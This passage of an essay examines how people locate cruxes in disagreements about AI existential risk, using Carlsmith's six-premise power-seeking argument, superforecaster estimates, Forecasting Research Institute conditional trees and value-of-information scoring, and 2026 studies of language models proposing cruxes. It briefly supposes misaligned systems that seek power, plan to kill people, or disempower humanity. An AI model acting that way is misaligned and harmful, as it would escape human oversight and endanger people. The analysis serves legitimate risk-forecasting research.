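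| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
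| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

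The highest total estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Without the two lowest reviewers, the span is still about 190-fold. The median is just under 3%, not far from Carlsmith's 5%, but it is a poor summary of estimates this spread out.

Some of the figures are uncertain. The computer scientist may have meant 0.99% for premise 1 instead of 99%, and may have misread premise 6. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* warned that some questions asked for rough probabilities of "imprecisely operationalized claims". Carlsmith accepted that people who disagreed about a premise might have understood it differently.

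### Splitting a disagreement into six parts

As with Bostrom and Goertzel, the ratios for the individual premises multiply to the ratio between two people's totals. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, with one term for each premise:

log(A/B) = log(a₁/b₁) + log(a₂/b₂) + … + log(a₆/b₆)

Here A and B are the two totals, a₁ and b₁ are the two people's probabilities for premise 1, and so on. In base 10, a term of 1 means the two probabilities for that premise differ by a factor of ten. A negative term means the person with the lower total gives that premise a higher probability.

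Lifland's total is about 13 times the engineer's:

| Premise | Lifland | Engineer | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 90% | 0.72 | −0.14 |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 75% | 80% | 0.94 | −0.03 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.95 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −0.05 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 0.13 |
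| All six | 30% | 2.3% | 13.2 | 1.12 |

Premise 4 accounts for 85% of the gap. The engineer is more worried than Lifland about timelines, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, so the two could argue at length about how hard alignment is without resolving their disagreement. Adopting Lifland's figure for premise 4 alone would raise the engineer's total to about 20%. The engineer says the premise 4 figure is low because warning shots and the reactions to them will probably prevent failures on that scale, which gives the two a specific claim to discuss.

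The premises also show a disagreement that isn't visible in the totals, as in the example of Ann and Cy. Wallace and the engineer both arrive at 2%, but Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070, while the engineer is nearly sure that someone will be able to but doubts that the systems will do much damage. If premise 1 came true, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%.

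Not every pair has such a clear crux. Lifland's overall probability is 74 times Garfinkel's, but Garfinkel is generally less worried, so the gap is spread across several premises. Premise 3 accounts for 37% of it, premise 5 for 23%, and premise 1 for 18%.

The premise that accounts for the largest share of the gap between two estimates may also not be a crux in CFAR's sense. Lifland's and Thorstad's estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, and premise 3, on how hard alignment is, again accounts for the largest share, 47%. But if Thorstad adopted Lifland's 75% for that premise, his total would still be under 0.02%, so he would still think the risk tiny.

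### Disagreements that belong to no premise

The split works only if both people accept the premises as a fair way to divide the question, and several reviewers didn't. Lifland thought Carlsmith should have asked what it would take to reach a safe state, not what it would take for a catastrophe to happen. The computer scientist complained that the framing ignores correlations between AI misuse by people and misaligned AI, and gave no figure for premise 3. Wallace suspected that learning to build APS systems at all is closely connected with learning to understand their goals, which would make premises 1 and 3 hard to separate.

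Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He worried that multiplying so many stages gives too low an answer. The 21-point gap can't be traced to any premise, so he and Carlsmith would have to discuss the method as well as AI to settle their differences.

Thorstad may be an even clearer case. Carlsmith later reported that Thorstad had come to think even 0.00002% "too generous", and wasn't convinced that anyone is in a position to estimate AI risk sensibly. Carlsmith suspected that this doubt was a bigger crux than the number. If so, attributing 47% of Thorstad's disagreement with Lifland to premise 3 is precise but leaves out the bigger crux.

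The exchange published as Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* shows how a crux can run through several premises. Soares worked mainly from a three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix:

| | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
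| The unsafe ones disempower humanity, causing an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% |

The third premise accounts for 55% of this gap and the second for 35%. But Soares said that using his own concept of a dangerous AI, instead of Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, might have moved some of their disagreement from one premise to the other, which would change these percentages.

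Soares gave much the same reason for his figures on both premises, that people will handle the problem badly. He expected developers under pressure to persuade themselves that a system was safe enough, and to retrain a system that was making plans to kill everybody until the plans stopped appearing. He also expected society to waste any warning shot, as he thought it had wasted COVID-19. Carlsmith thought there would be a much bigger reaction than that if the head of an AI company saw a system planning to kill everybody. He pointed to the strong responses to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were far smaller disasters. He agreed that he and Soares probably had a background disagreement about the world's competence, and suggested turning it into specific predictions.

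Competence affects at least three of the six premises but is not one of them. The two men found it by talking, but they used the premises as an agenda. Without the premises, Soares might have written a general essay on why he was pessimistic. Nanda came close to the same point by asking for warning shots to have a separate place in the argument.

### Does multiplying six premises make the answer too low?

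Soares's main objection to the method was what his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People like to seem reasonably uncertain, so they avoid extreme probabilities. If they assign about 50% to each of n premises, their product will be about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Three premises give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Soares observed that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean (4.4%), and worried that the result came mostly from the format.

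Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so the error has to come from the probabilities people put in. In an invented example, a catastrophe needs three separate failures of oversight. There is a 50% chance that society is competent, in which case each failure has a 10% chance, and a 50% chance that it is incompetent, in which case each has a 90% chance. Each failure is 50% likely on its own, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the first failure is strong evidence that society is incompetent, so the second is now 82% likely, and after two failures the third is 89% likely. The correct total is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36.5%, roughly three times what someone gets if they forget to raise the later figures.

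Carlsmith had anticipated some of this, warning that people might not fully imagine the earlier premises being true and that extra premises might drag the total down. The shorter version of his argument was partly a response to these problems. It gives almost the same answer, but he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between versions, so it isn't an independent check. He also gave versions in which the premises are that things will go well. Soares replied that these didn't help, because only one premise has to be true for humanity to survive, so reasonable-looking uncertainty pushes the chance of survival up to 63/64.

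Soares thought a better test was an argument in which survival requires several conditions. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these had probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, multiplying them would give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found this helpful but answered that survival doesn't strictly require all three, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem.

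His more general reply was that some claims do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. He thinks a good argument has as many premises as the subject needs, and that any underlying factor that makes several premises true together should be a premise itself. This seems right, but by that standard his own argument should have had a premise about society's competence.

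The reviews provide a little evidence about the bias. Soares got 69% from quick figures for all six premises, compared with 77% from three, even though he was watching for the bias. Kokotajlo's product was also lower than his direct estimate. Both differences are in the direction Soares predicted, but both reviewers already believed the fallacy was real, and part of each gap may reflect scenarios that the six premises exclude. Most of the other reviewers' overall figures are just the products of their premise estimates, so there is no separate estimate to compare them with.

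Even if the bias is real, it may not matter much for finding cruxes. If two people underestimate the later premises by similar factors, both totals will be too low, but the ratios between their figures will hardly change. The bias does matter if only one of them adjusts for correlations, because a difference in how they condition on the earlier premises will then look like a disagreement about AI.

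### Why 5% became more than 10%

Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% within a year. In a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he said he had become more worried about premises 2 to 5 in particular, but he hadn't settled on new figures for them. Multiplying each of those four probabilities by 1.19 is enough to double the estimate. Premise 3, for instance, would go from 40% to 48%. Small changes of opinion that would be hard to defend individually can combine into what looks like a major change of mind.

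His fullest explanation is in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), an essay about people who become more worried each time an impressive AI appears, even though they expected it to appear. He had put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 65% and the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Dividing the second by the first gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems were built, which implied he was about 92% confident that things would be fine. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that confidence implied.

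In this case, the model helped change a belief. The 5% seemed acceptable to Carlsmith until he used premise 1 to work out what it implied about a world with APS systems. That calculation needs only two numbers, though, so it didn't require a six-premise argument. He also used his expected fear as evidence, which is open to question. He acknowledged that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash just because they know they'll be scared on the plane, but he trusted his future self more than that.

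The reviews probably contributed. In the essay, Carlsmith thanks Kokotajlo for pointing out some of these dynamics years earlier and directs readers to Kokotajlo's review. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said he was thinking of revising premise 5, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely to end in full disempowerment than he had allowed. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had also made a point similar to the essay's, objecting that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen.

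At the March 2022 talk, Carlsmith said he was "disturbed by the amount of disagreement" among the reviewers and was "hazily" taking it into account. He also worried that using so many premises had lowered his answer. He therefore had at least three reasons to change his estimate, and he never said how much each contributed. In the 2023 essay, he considered whether new evidence could justify the change and acknowledged that he might simply have been wrong in 2021.

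### Superforecasters estimate the premises

Most of the reviewers already knew the debate about AI risk well. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports superforecasters' answers to the same questions, which the forecasting company Good Judgment collected with Open Philanthropy's funding. Twenty-one superforecasters, some of them also AI experts, reviewed the report and first gave their probabilities alone. They then worked as a team on a shared platform, where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in, and they had a final chance to update in May 2023. The figures below are medians of everyone's last forecast, with running products for comparison.

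| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Super-forecasters | Carlsmith, product so far | Super-forecasters, product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

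These superforecasters were sceptical generalists, but they were more worried than Carlsmith both that powerful AI is coming and that it will be hard to align. After three premises, their running product is twice his. After four, the two are nearly level, so they would roughly agree about the chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage. They disagree mainly about premise 5, whether such a failure would grow until people permanently lost control. Their estimates for it differ by a factor of eight, far more than for any other premise. Nobody could have learned this by comparing the totals of 1% and 5%, and it is probably the best example of Carlsmith's structure locating a disagreement that wasn't obvious beforehand.

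The superforecasters' direct estimate for all six premises together was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for each premise. This gap looks like the multiple stage fallacy, which Good Judgment had added a survey question about, but it is weak evidence of a bias because a group's median total doesn't have to equal the product of its median premises. For the ten earlier reviewers who gave a figure for every premise, the discrepancy goes the other way: the medians multiply to 12.8%, while the median of their individual products is 6.3%.

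The superforecasters' answers to related questions were also hard to reconcile. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 but an 80% chance of APS systems by then. Carlsmith noted that the definitions differ, but he wasn't sure they differ enough to justify such a large gap. If AGI did arrive by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying this by their 40% gives 2.4% for that route alone. The later deadline may explain why this is higher than 1%, but the difference is another reason not to rely on any one of their totals.

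Carlsmith said the results had moved him somewhat, but not heavily, and gave no new figure. He hadn't found the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and he didn't know how far to trust their numbers on such long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would think the risk lower than he did. He was especially reluctant to defer on premise 6, because whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely a question of ethics.

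Carlsmith became "somewhat more skeptical" of his own reasoning because superforecasters tend to give lower numbers, even after spending some time on the arguments. Other outside evidence also contributed, such as the fact that financial markets don't seem to be pricing in explosive growth from AI. He argued that he had to lower his estimate at least a little, since he would have raised it or become more confident if the superforecasters had given higher numbers.

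The exercise traced the disagreement fairly precisely to premises 4 to 6, and Carlsmith changed his estimate mainly because of the superforecasters' overall scepticism. He thought much of their skill might lie in how they weigh familiar considerations, which is harder to argue about than a missing consideration.

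## Conditional trees: measuring which questions would change minds

Carlsmith's reviewers had to work with his six premises, even if they thought he had divided the question badly. From 2022, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people to name their own cruxes, then measured how informative each crux was. McCaslin and colleagues published the results in August 2024.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts, whom they found mainly through the institute's funders and contacts. Thirteen put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. Because so many of the experts were worried, the researchers also interviewed three superforecasters, who all put the risk below 10%.

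### An hour with an expert

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer briefly explained conditional trees and mentioned a $1,000 prize for anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. The expert then gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, which was the ultimate question, U. Under the script, interviewers had to get one overall probability and could not accept one that assumed nobody would act on the problem.

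Building the tree took most of the hour. The interviewer asked what could happen by a certain date, usually 2030, that would raise the expert's P(U) the most. The event had to be at least 10% likely, which ruled out terrifying but very unlikely events. After some brainstorming, the expert picked the best candidate or combined several, added detail, and estimated P(U) if it happened. The interviewer drew the result on a shared diagram and moved on to later dates, usually 2050 and then 2070, looking for a stronger sign of danger further along the same path.

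Suppose an expert puts the risk from AI at 10%. That estimate would rise to 15% if developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2030, and to 30% if, in addition, nobody has found a reliable way to align such systems by 2050. This tree is a very simple Bayesian network with two nodes, which multiply the risk by 1.5 and then by 2. It follows only the path on which both events happen.

To fill in the other branches, you also need to know how likely the events are. If the expert gives the first event a 20% chance, P(U) must be 8.75% if it doesn't happen, so that the weighted average of the two branches is 10%. The interviewers didn't routinely ask for the events' probabilities, and later wrote that they should have. The interviews therefore supplied ideas for questions, and the probabilities came from a separate survey.

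Most of the ideas were too vague to forecast. For example, one expert's node was the arrival of Carlsmith's APS systems. The institute's question writers turned this into whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed. The new question has a clear answer, but it is about Carlsmith's opinion. The writers produced 75 questions in all.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute answering each of the 75 questions. McCaslin and colleagues then shortened the list using these answers and rankings from colleagues who stood in for the experts. The superforecasters rated 13 of the questions in depth and were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven worried experts had less time, so each rated only three or six questions.

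### Turning a change of mind into a score

A good crux has a real chance of happening and would make a large difference to the forecast. Value of information (VOI) combines the two:

VOI = P(c) × KL[P(U | c), P(U)] + P(not c) × KL[P(U | not c), P(U)]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. If a forecast for a yes-or-no question moves from p to q, it is:

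KL[q, p] = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The divergence is zero if the forecast doesn't change, and grows as q gets further from p. It is much larger for a move from 1% to 3% than for one from 50% to 52%. The unit is the bit if the logarithms are in base 2.

VOI is how far you expect your forecast to move when you learn whether c happened. It is also how much you expect that knowledge to improve your score on U, if the score is the logarithm of the probability you gave to the outcome that occurs.

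People who are nearly certain about U can't get a high VOI from any question, because they think they have little left to learn. To compare people fairly, McCaslin and colleagues divided each person's VOI by the largest value it could have, which is the entropy of U:

H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

Entropy measures uncertainty about U. It is 1 bit when P(U) is 50% and falls towards zero as P(U) approaches 0% or 100%. It is also the maximum possible VOI, which is the VOI of asking an oracle whether U will happen. Dividing a question's VOI by the entropy gives its percent of maximum, or POM VOI. A score of 5% means that someone expects the answer to the question to remove a twentieth of their uncertainty about U.

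Here are two examples that use the institute's figures, with the calculation in bits:

| | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 25% | 1% |
| P(c) | 20% | 20% |
| P(U given c) | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| P(U given not c) | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| KL if c happens | 0.178 | 0.0253 |
| KL if c doesn't happen | 0.0082 | 0.0033 |
| VOI | 0.042 | 0.0077 |
| H(U) | 0.811 | 0.0808 |
| POM VOI | about 5% | about 9.5% |

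For the worried person, c is good news, and VOI is 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.0082, or about 0.042 bits. For the sceptic, c would more than triple the risk, and the same calculation gives 0.0077 bits. If c happened, the worried person's forecast would move by almost 19 percentage points and the sceptic's by less than 2.5. But the sceptic's question has nearly twice the POM VOI, because someone at 1% has much less uncertainty to remove.

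The examples also show that a good question can have a low percentage score. An event with a one-in-five chance of happening scores only about 5%, even though it would cut someone's risk estimate by three quarters.

Inconsistent forecasts can produce a high VOI even when a question is uninformative. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* provides code that deliberately accepts such forecasts, on the theory that an event must be informative if thinking about it changed your mind about U. If someone starts at 10%, thinks about c, and then says 13% whether or not c happens, the answer to c makes no difference to their forecast, but the formula still gives a POM VOI of 1.4%. That is higher than the VOI of all but four of the 13 questions in the institute's study.

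McCaslin and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only for P(U), P(c) and P(U | c), which together determine P(U | not c). Their survey also asked people to revise impossible answers. Forecasters often gave such answers at first, making the probability of both c and U higher than the probability of U.

### Nine times as informative as what?

The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025; a gap this large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally informative). Among questions resolving later, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than every popular question.

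The table gives the average POM VOI for seven of the interview questions and for the popular question that the superforecasters found most informative.

| Question | Resolves by | Super-forecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, their money or free movement | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
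| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
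| Popular question: OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |

The superforecasters' best question still left them with almost 94% of their uncertainty, and its score came mostly from one person. One person also accounted for most of the runner-up's score. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance, but would have raised P(U) from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of this person's total risk depended on one unlikely event. That gives a POM VOI of 25%, while the other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5%.

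McCaslin and colleagues kept outlier answers because an outlier among eight people might represent a real faction in a larger group. Keeping them is reasonable for finding cruxes, but it makes the ranking fragile. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant. Deep learning revenue ranked second among the 2030 questions, although every superforecaster had given it no value in their one-minute answer.

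The ninefold advantage is less fragile. If the question about shutting people out had scored 0.5%, the interview questions resolving by 2030 would still have scored more than six times as high on average as the popular ones. But the comparison also favors the interviews because most of their questions had passed a screening for informativeness, done partly by the same eight superforecasters, while the researchers chose the popular questions mainly by how many people had used them. The popular questions included ones about AI playing chess and making films, both of which scored 0.00%. People write such questions because they find the subject interesting, and McCaslin and colleagues say it shouldn't be surprising that a deliberate search for cruxes did better.

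The raters were also unusual, because all eight superforecasters were sceptics, with an average P(U) of 0.25%, and had already taken part in the institute's long adversarial collaboration on AI risk. The worried experts, whose average was 16.8%, rated only two popular questions. One, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, scored 4.19% with them and 0.14% with the superforecasters. Only four experts answered it, but the result suggests the ninefold figure might not hold for people who take the risk more seriously.

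The study also doesn't show how much the tree contributed. An hour with an expert, followed by careful work from a team of question writers, might produce good questions without a tree. The evidence for the format itself is that many experts said it made them think in new ways.

### One event, two opposite updates

The question on which the two groups differed most was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. It was the experts' best question, scoring 14.71%, and on average a "yes" multiplied their estimates of the risk by 1.5. It scored only 0.37% with the superforecasters, and a "yes" lowered their estimates, multiplying them by 0.8.

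McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the experts and superforecasters may have interpreted the same sentence differently. A world with no aligned AGI could be one where every AGI is misaligned, or one where nobody has built an AGI. The experts may have been thinking of the first and the superforecasters of the second. If so, their answers differed more because they imagined different worlds than because they disagreed about how dangerous a misaligned AGI would be.

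This is the study's best example of a hidden disagreement, but the evidence is weak. Six experts answered the question, and the researchers couldn't rule out noise as the cause of differences between the groups. They could have checked the explanation with a follow-up question about how likely it was that nobody would build an AGI by 2070.

McCaslin and colleagues also suggest that regulators who mainly track AI capabilities and investment may be overvaluing those signals, because the experts cared more about alignment and actual harm. But a question about growth in deep learning revenue, a measure of commercial progress, was the third most informative for the superforecasters.

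### Warnings that arrive too late

The superforecasters' top two questions describe disasters. The first resolves "yes" only if AI systems kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and a panel of experts then judges that the world's response hasn't noticeably reduced the risk. The second requires one of several events in some country, such as AI systems freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year. Anyone who waited for signs like these before acting would have very little time left and might no longer have much power to act.

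Such questions can score highly because the scoring has no term for time. In decision analysis, the value of information usually means how much better having it makes your choices. The institute's VOI measures only how far your beliefs would move, so an event can score well even if it comes too late to change any decision. The interviews may have added to the problem. The researchers noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, and thought their interview technique might have encouraged this.

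Some of the better questions would give earlier warning. The one on extinction-level pathogens asks whether experts think such pathogens are possible and will soon be practical to make at fairly low cost. The answer could be "yes" before anyone has been harmed. This was the question the superforecasters most agreed was informative, although none of them gave a "yes" more than a 5.2% chance.

A high VOI also doesn't show that preventing the event would make anyone safer, because an event, like a smoke alarm going off, can be a sign of danger without adding to it. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, Will Aldred was surprised that the experts seemed to think extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot as without one. A warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten governments and companies into acting. The experts'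 conditional probabilities include both effects, and the study can't separate them.

### Whose tree?

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* raises the more basic objection that people may disagree about a model's structure as well as its numbers. In its example, Arjun thinks the competence of institutions determines how well society handles many different crises, while Bernice has a separate opinion about each crisis.

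Scoring questions one at a time hides this. If two questions about different crises each have a POM VOI of 3%, the pair might give Arjun little more than 3% and Bernice about 6%. Carlsmith and Soares had a similar problem when their views of society's competence affected several premises at once.

The interviews allowed for different structures because each expert chose their own nodes, but the rating survey gave everyone questions from a single list. To recover some of the structure, McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters about combinations of four of their best questions. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers, and each person had to say how likely each set was and what P(U) would be if it came true. Seven people did this. On average, their P(U) would rise to 10.7 times its current value if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3 times its current value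 if none did.

This goes further than the institute's other project on the subject, since *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the correlations between its cruxes as an open question. But the worried experts never did the exercise, so it couldn't show whether the two groups connect the events differently. The exercise also takes a lot of work, because every extra question doubles the number of combinations.

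Two of the seven superforecasters had raised their estimates of P(U) since the main survey in July 2023, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five hadn't changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues say that recent events or the exercise of thinking through scenarios might explain the increases, but we can't tell without a comparison group.

Rating 13 questions took 24 interviews, a team of writers and many hours of forecasting. Experts who had been happy to suggest cruxes were much less willing to score them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend the full process only for especially important topics, and suggest that language models might take over some of the work.

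### Can language models find cruxes cheaply?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether they could. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write cruxes for 293 questions on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. For each question, a model saw up to ten news articles and wrote one crux that should have an answer within a 30-day window. A separate model then worked out whether and when the crux had come true.

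Dai and colleagues scored each crux by comparing the average market price in the 24 hours before it resolved with the average in the 24 hours after, using the same divergence formula as the institute. A crux with no clear answer scored zero. They couldn't calculate the VOI of any single crux because they couldn't see how the price would have moved if it had resolved the other way. But averaging over many cruxes gives an estimate of how good a model is at writing them.

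| Source of the crux | Average score in bits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (lowest of the eight) | 0.009 |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 |
| The best moment in the window, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 |

Only the top three models did significantly better than choosing a moment at random. Prices move all the time, so nearly half of the best model's score could be movement that would have happened anyway. The biggest move in a month often comes from news that nobody could have predicted, so the hindsight figure isn't a realistic target. Scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90), so the newer models now available would probably do better.

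Two cruxes about the jewels stolen from the Louvre show how much a crux's score depends on its wording. Traders were betting on whether any of the jewels would be returned by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. When police arrested two people, the market moved and the first crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted to most of the news, and the second crux scored 0.002 bits. The institute's question writers faced the same problem when they turned experts' vague ideas into precise questions.

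*CruxBench* has a big advantage over the institute's study because it measures how far beliefs moved instead of how far people expected them to move. When Dai and colleagues gave three other models Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes and the answers to them, the models' average error on the market questions, measured by the Brier score, fell from 0.198 to 0.176. But the method needs market prices that reflect what people believe. A bet on human extinction can't pay the winner, so its price would be a poor guide to those beliefs.

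The other study, *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026), compared the cruxes a model predicts with the points on which its own forecasts later differ. Models forecast the same event many times from scratch. A crux was a factual question on which these attempts took different sides, and whose answer might have changed the forecast. The researchers found the cruxes by comparing the attempts in pairs, and separately asked a model to predict them in advance.

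They tested this on 59 college basketball games, with nine forecasts of each, and on 15 events from Metaculus, with about 30 forecasts of each. Since two cruxes can mean the same thing in different words, they grouped cruxes with similar meanings. They then counted the groups that contained both a predicted crux and one found in the forecasts, and compared that count with what they would get by randomly shuffling the labels "predicted" and "found".

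| | Groups with both kinds | After random shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The models mostly predicted different questions from the ones that divided their forecasts. If the predictions had been as good as a random sample of the real cruxes, the two columns would have been about equal. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while one of the cruxes from the forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

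Asking for more specific predictions narrowed the basketball gap by about a third. Reading a single finished forecast worked better than asking in advance. It did about as well as a random sample of the real cruxes for the Metaculus events, but worse for basketball.

The study has its own limits. The basketball forecasts came mainly from a very small model, and for the Metaculus events the predicting model hadn't seen the web pages that the forecasts drew on. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, so the models may have missed mostly unimportant ones. And VOI is supposed to measure how much a question would move forecasts, but a question on which forecasts vary wouldn't always move them much.

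Still, the result raises a question about the institute's interviews, which also relied on people to say in advance what would change their minds. Nobody has shown that experts are better at this than small language models. Reber and colleagues could check a model's predictions because the model can forecast the same game nine times with no memory of its earlier attempts. An expert can't, so the nearest equivalent is to wait until a crux resolves and ask for a new forecast, as McCaslin and colleagues proposed to do once the 2030 questions have answers.

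## The adversarial collaboration: eight weeks of looking for cruxes

In the spring of 2023, shortly before superforecasters rated the questions from the conditional trees project, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more direct approach. It asked people with opposite views of AI risk to spend eight weeks looking for cruxes together.

### A tournament that changed few minds

The idea came from a puzzle in an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that 169 forecasters worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and trying to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts), and the rest were experts on particular risks. Nobody could check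 a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. It also gave prizes for well-written reasoning.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the groups disagreed most about AI, even though they often agreed about what it would be able to do in the next few years. In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) found "minimal convergence of beliefs" after months of debate and millions of words. They said their most puzzling scientific question was why people offered rewards for persuading each other had not come closer together.

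Readers offered some simple explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Damien Laird wrote that discussion within teams had dwindled. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

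### Twenty-two people and 250 ideas

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, which was designed partly to test these explanations. It was an adversarial collaboration, an exercise in which opponents learn to state each other's position fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

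The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive and questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views, then tried to think of events by 2030 that would change their minds.

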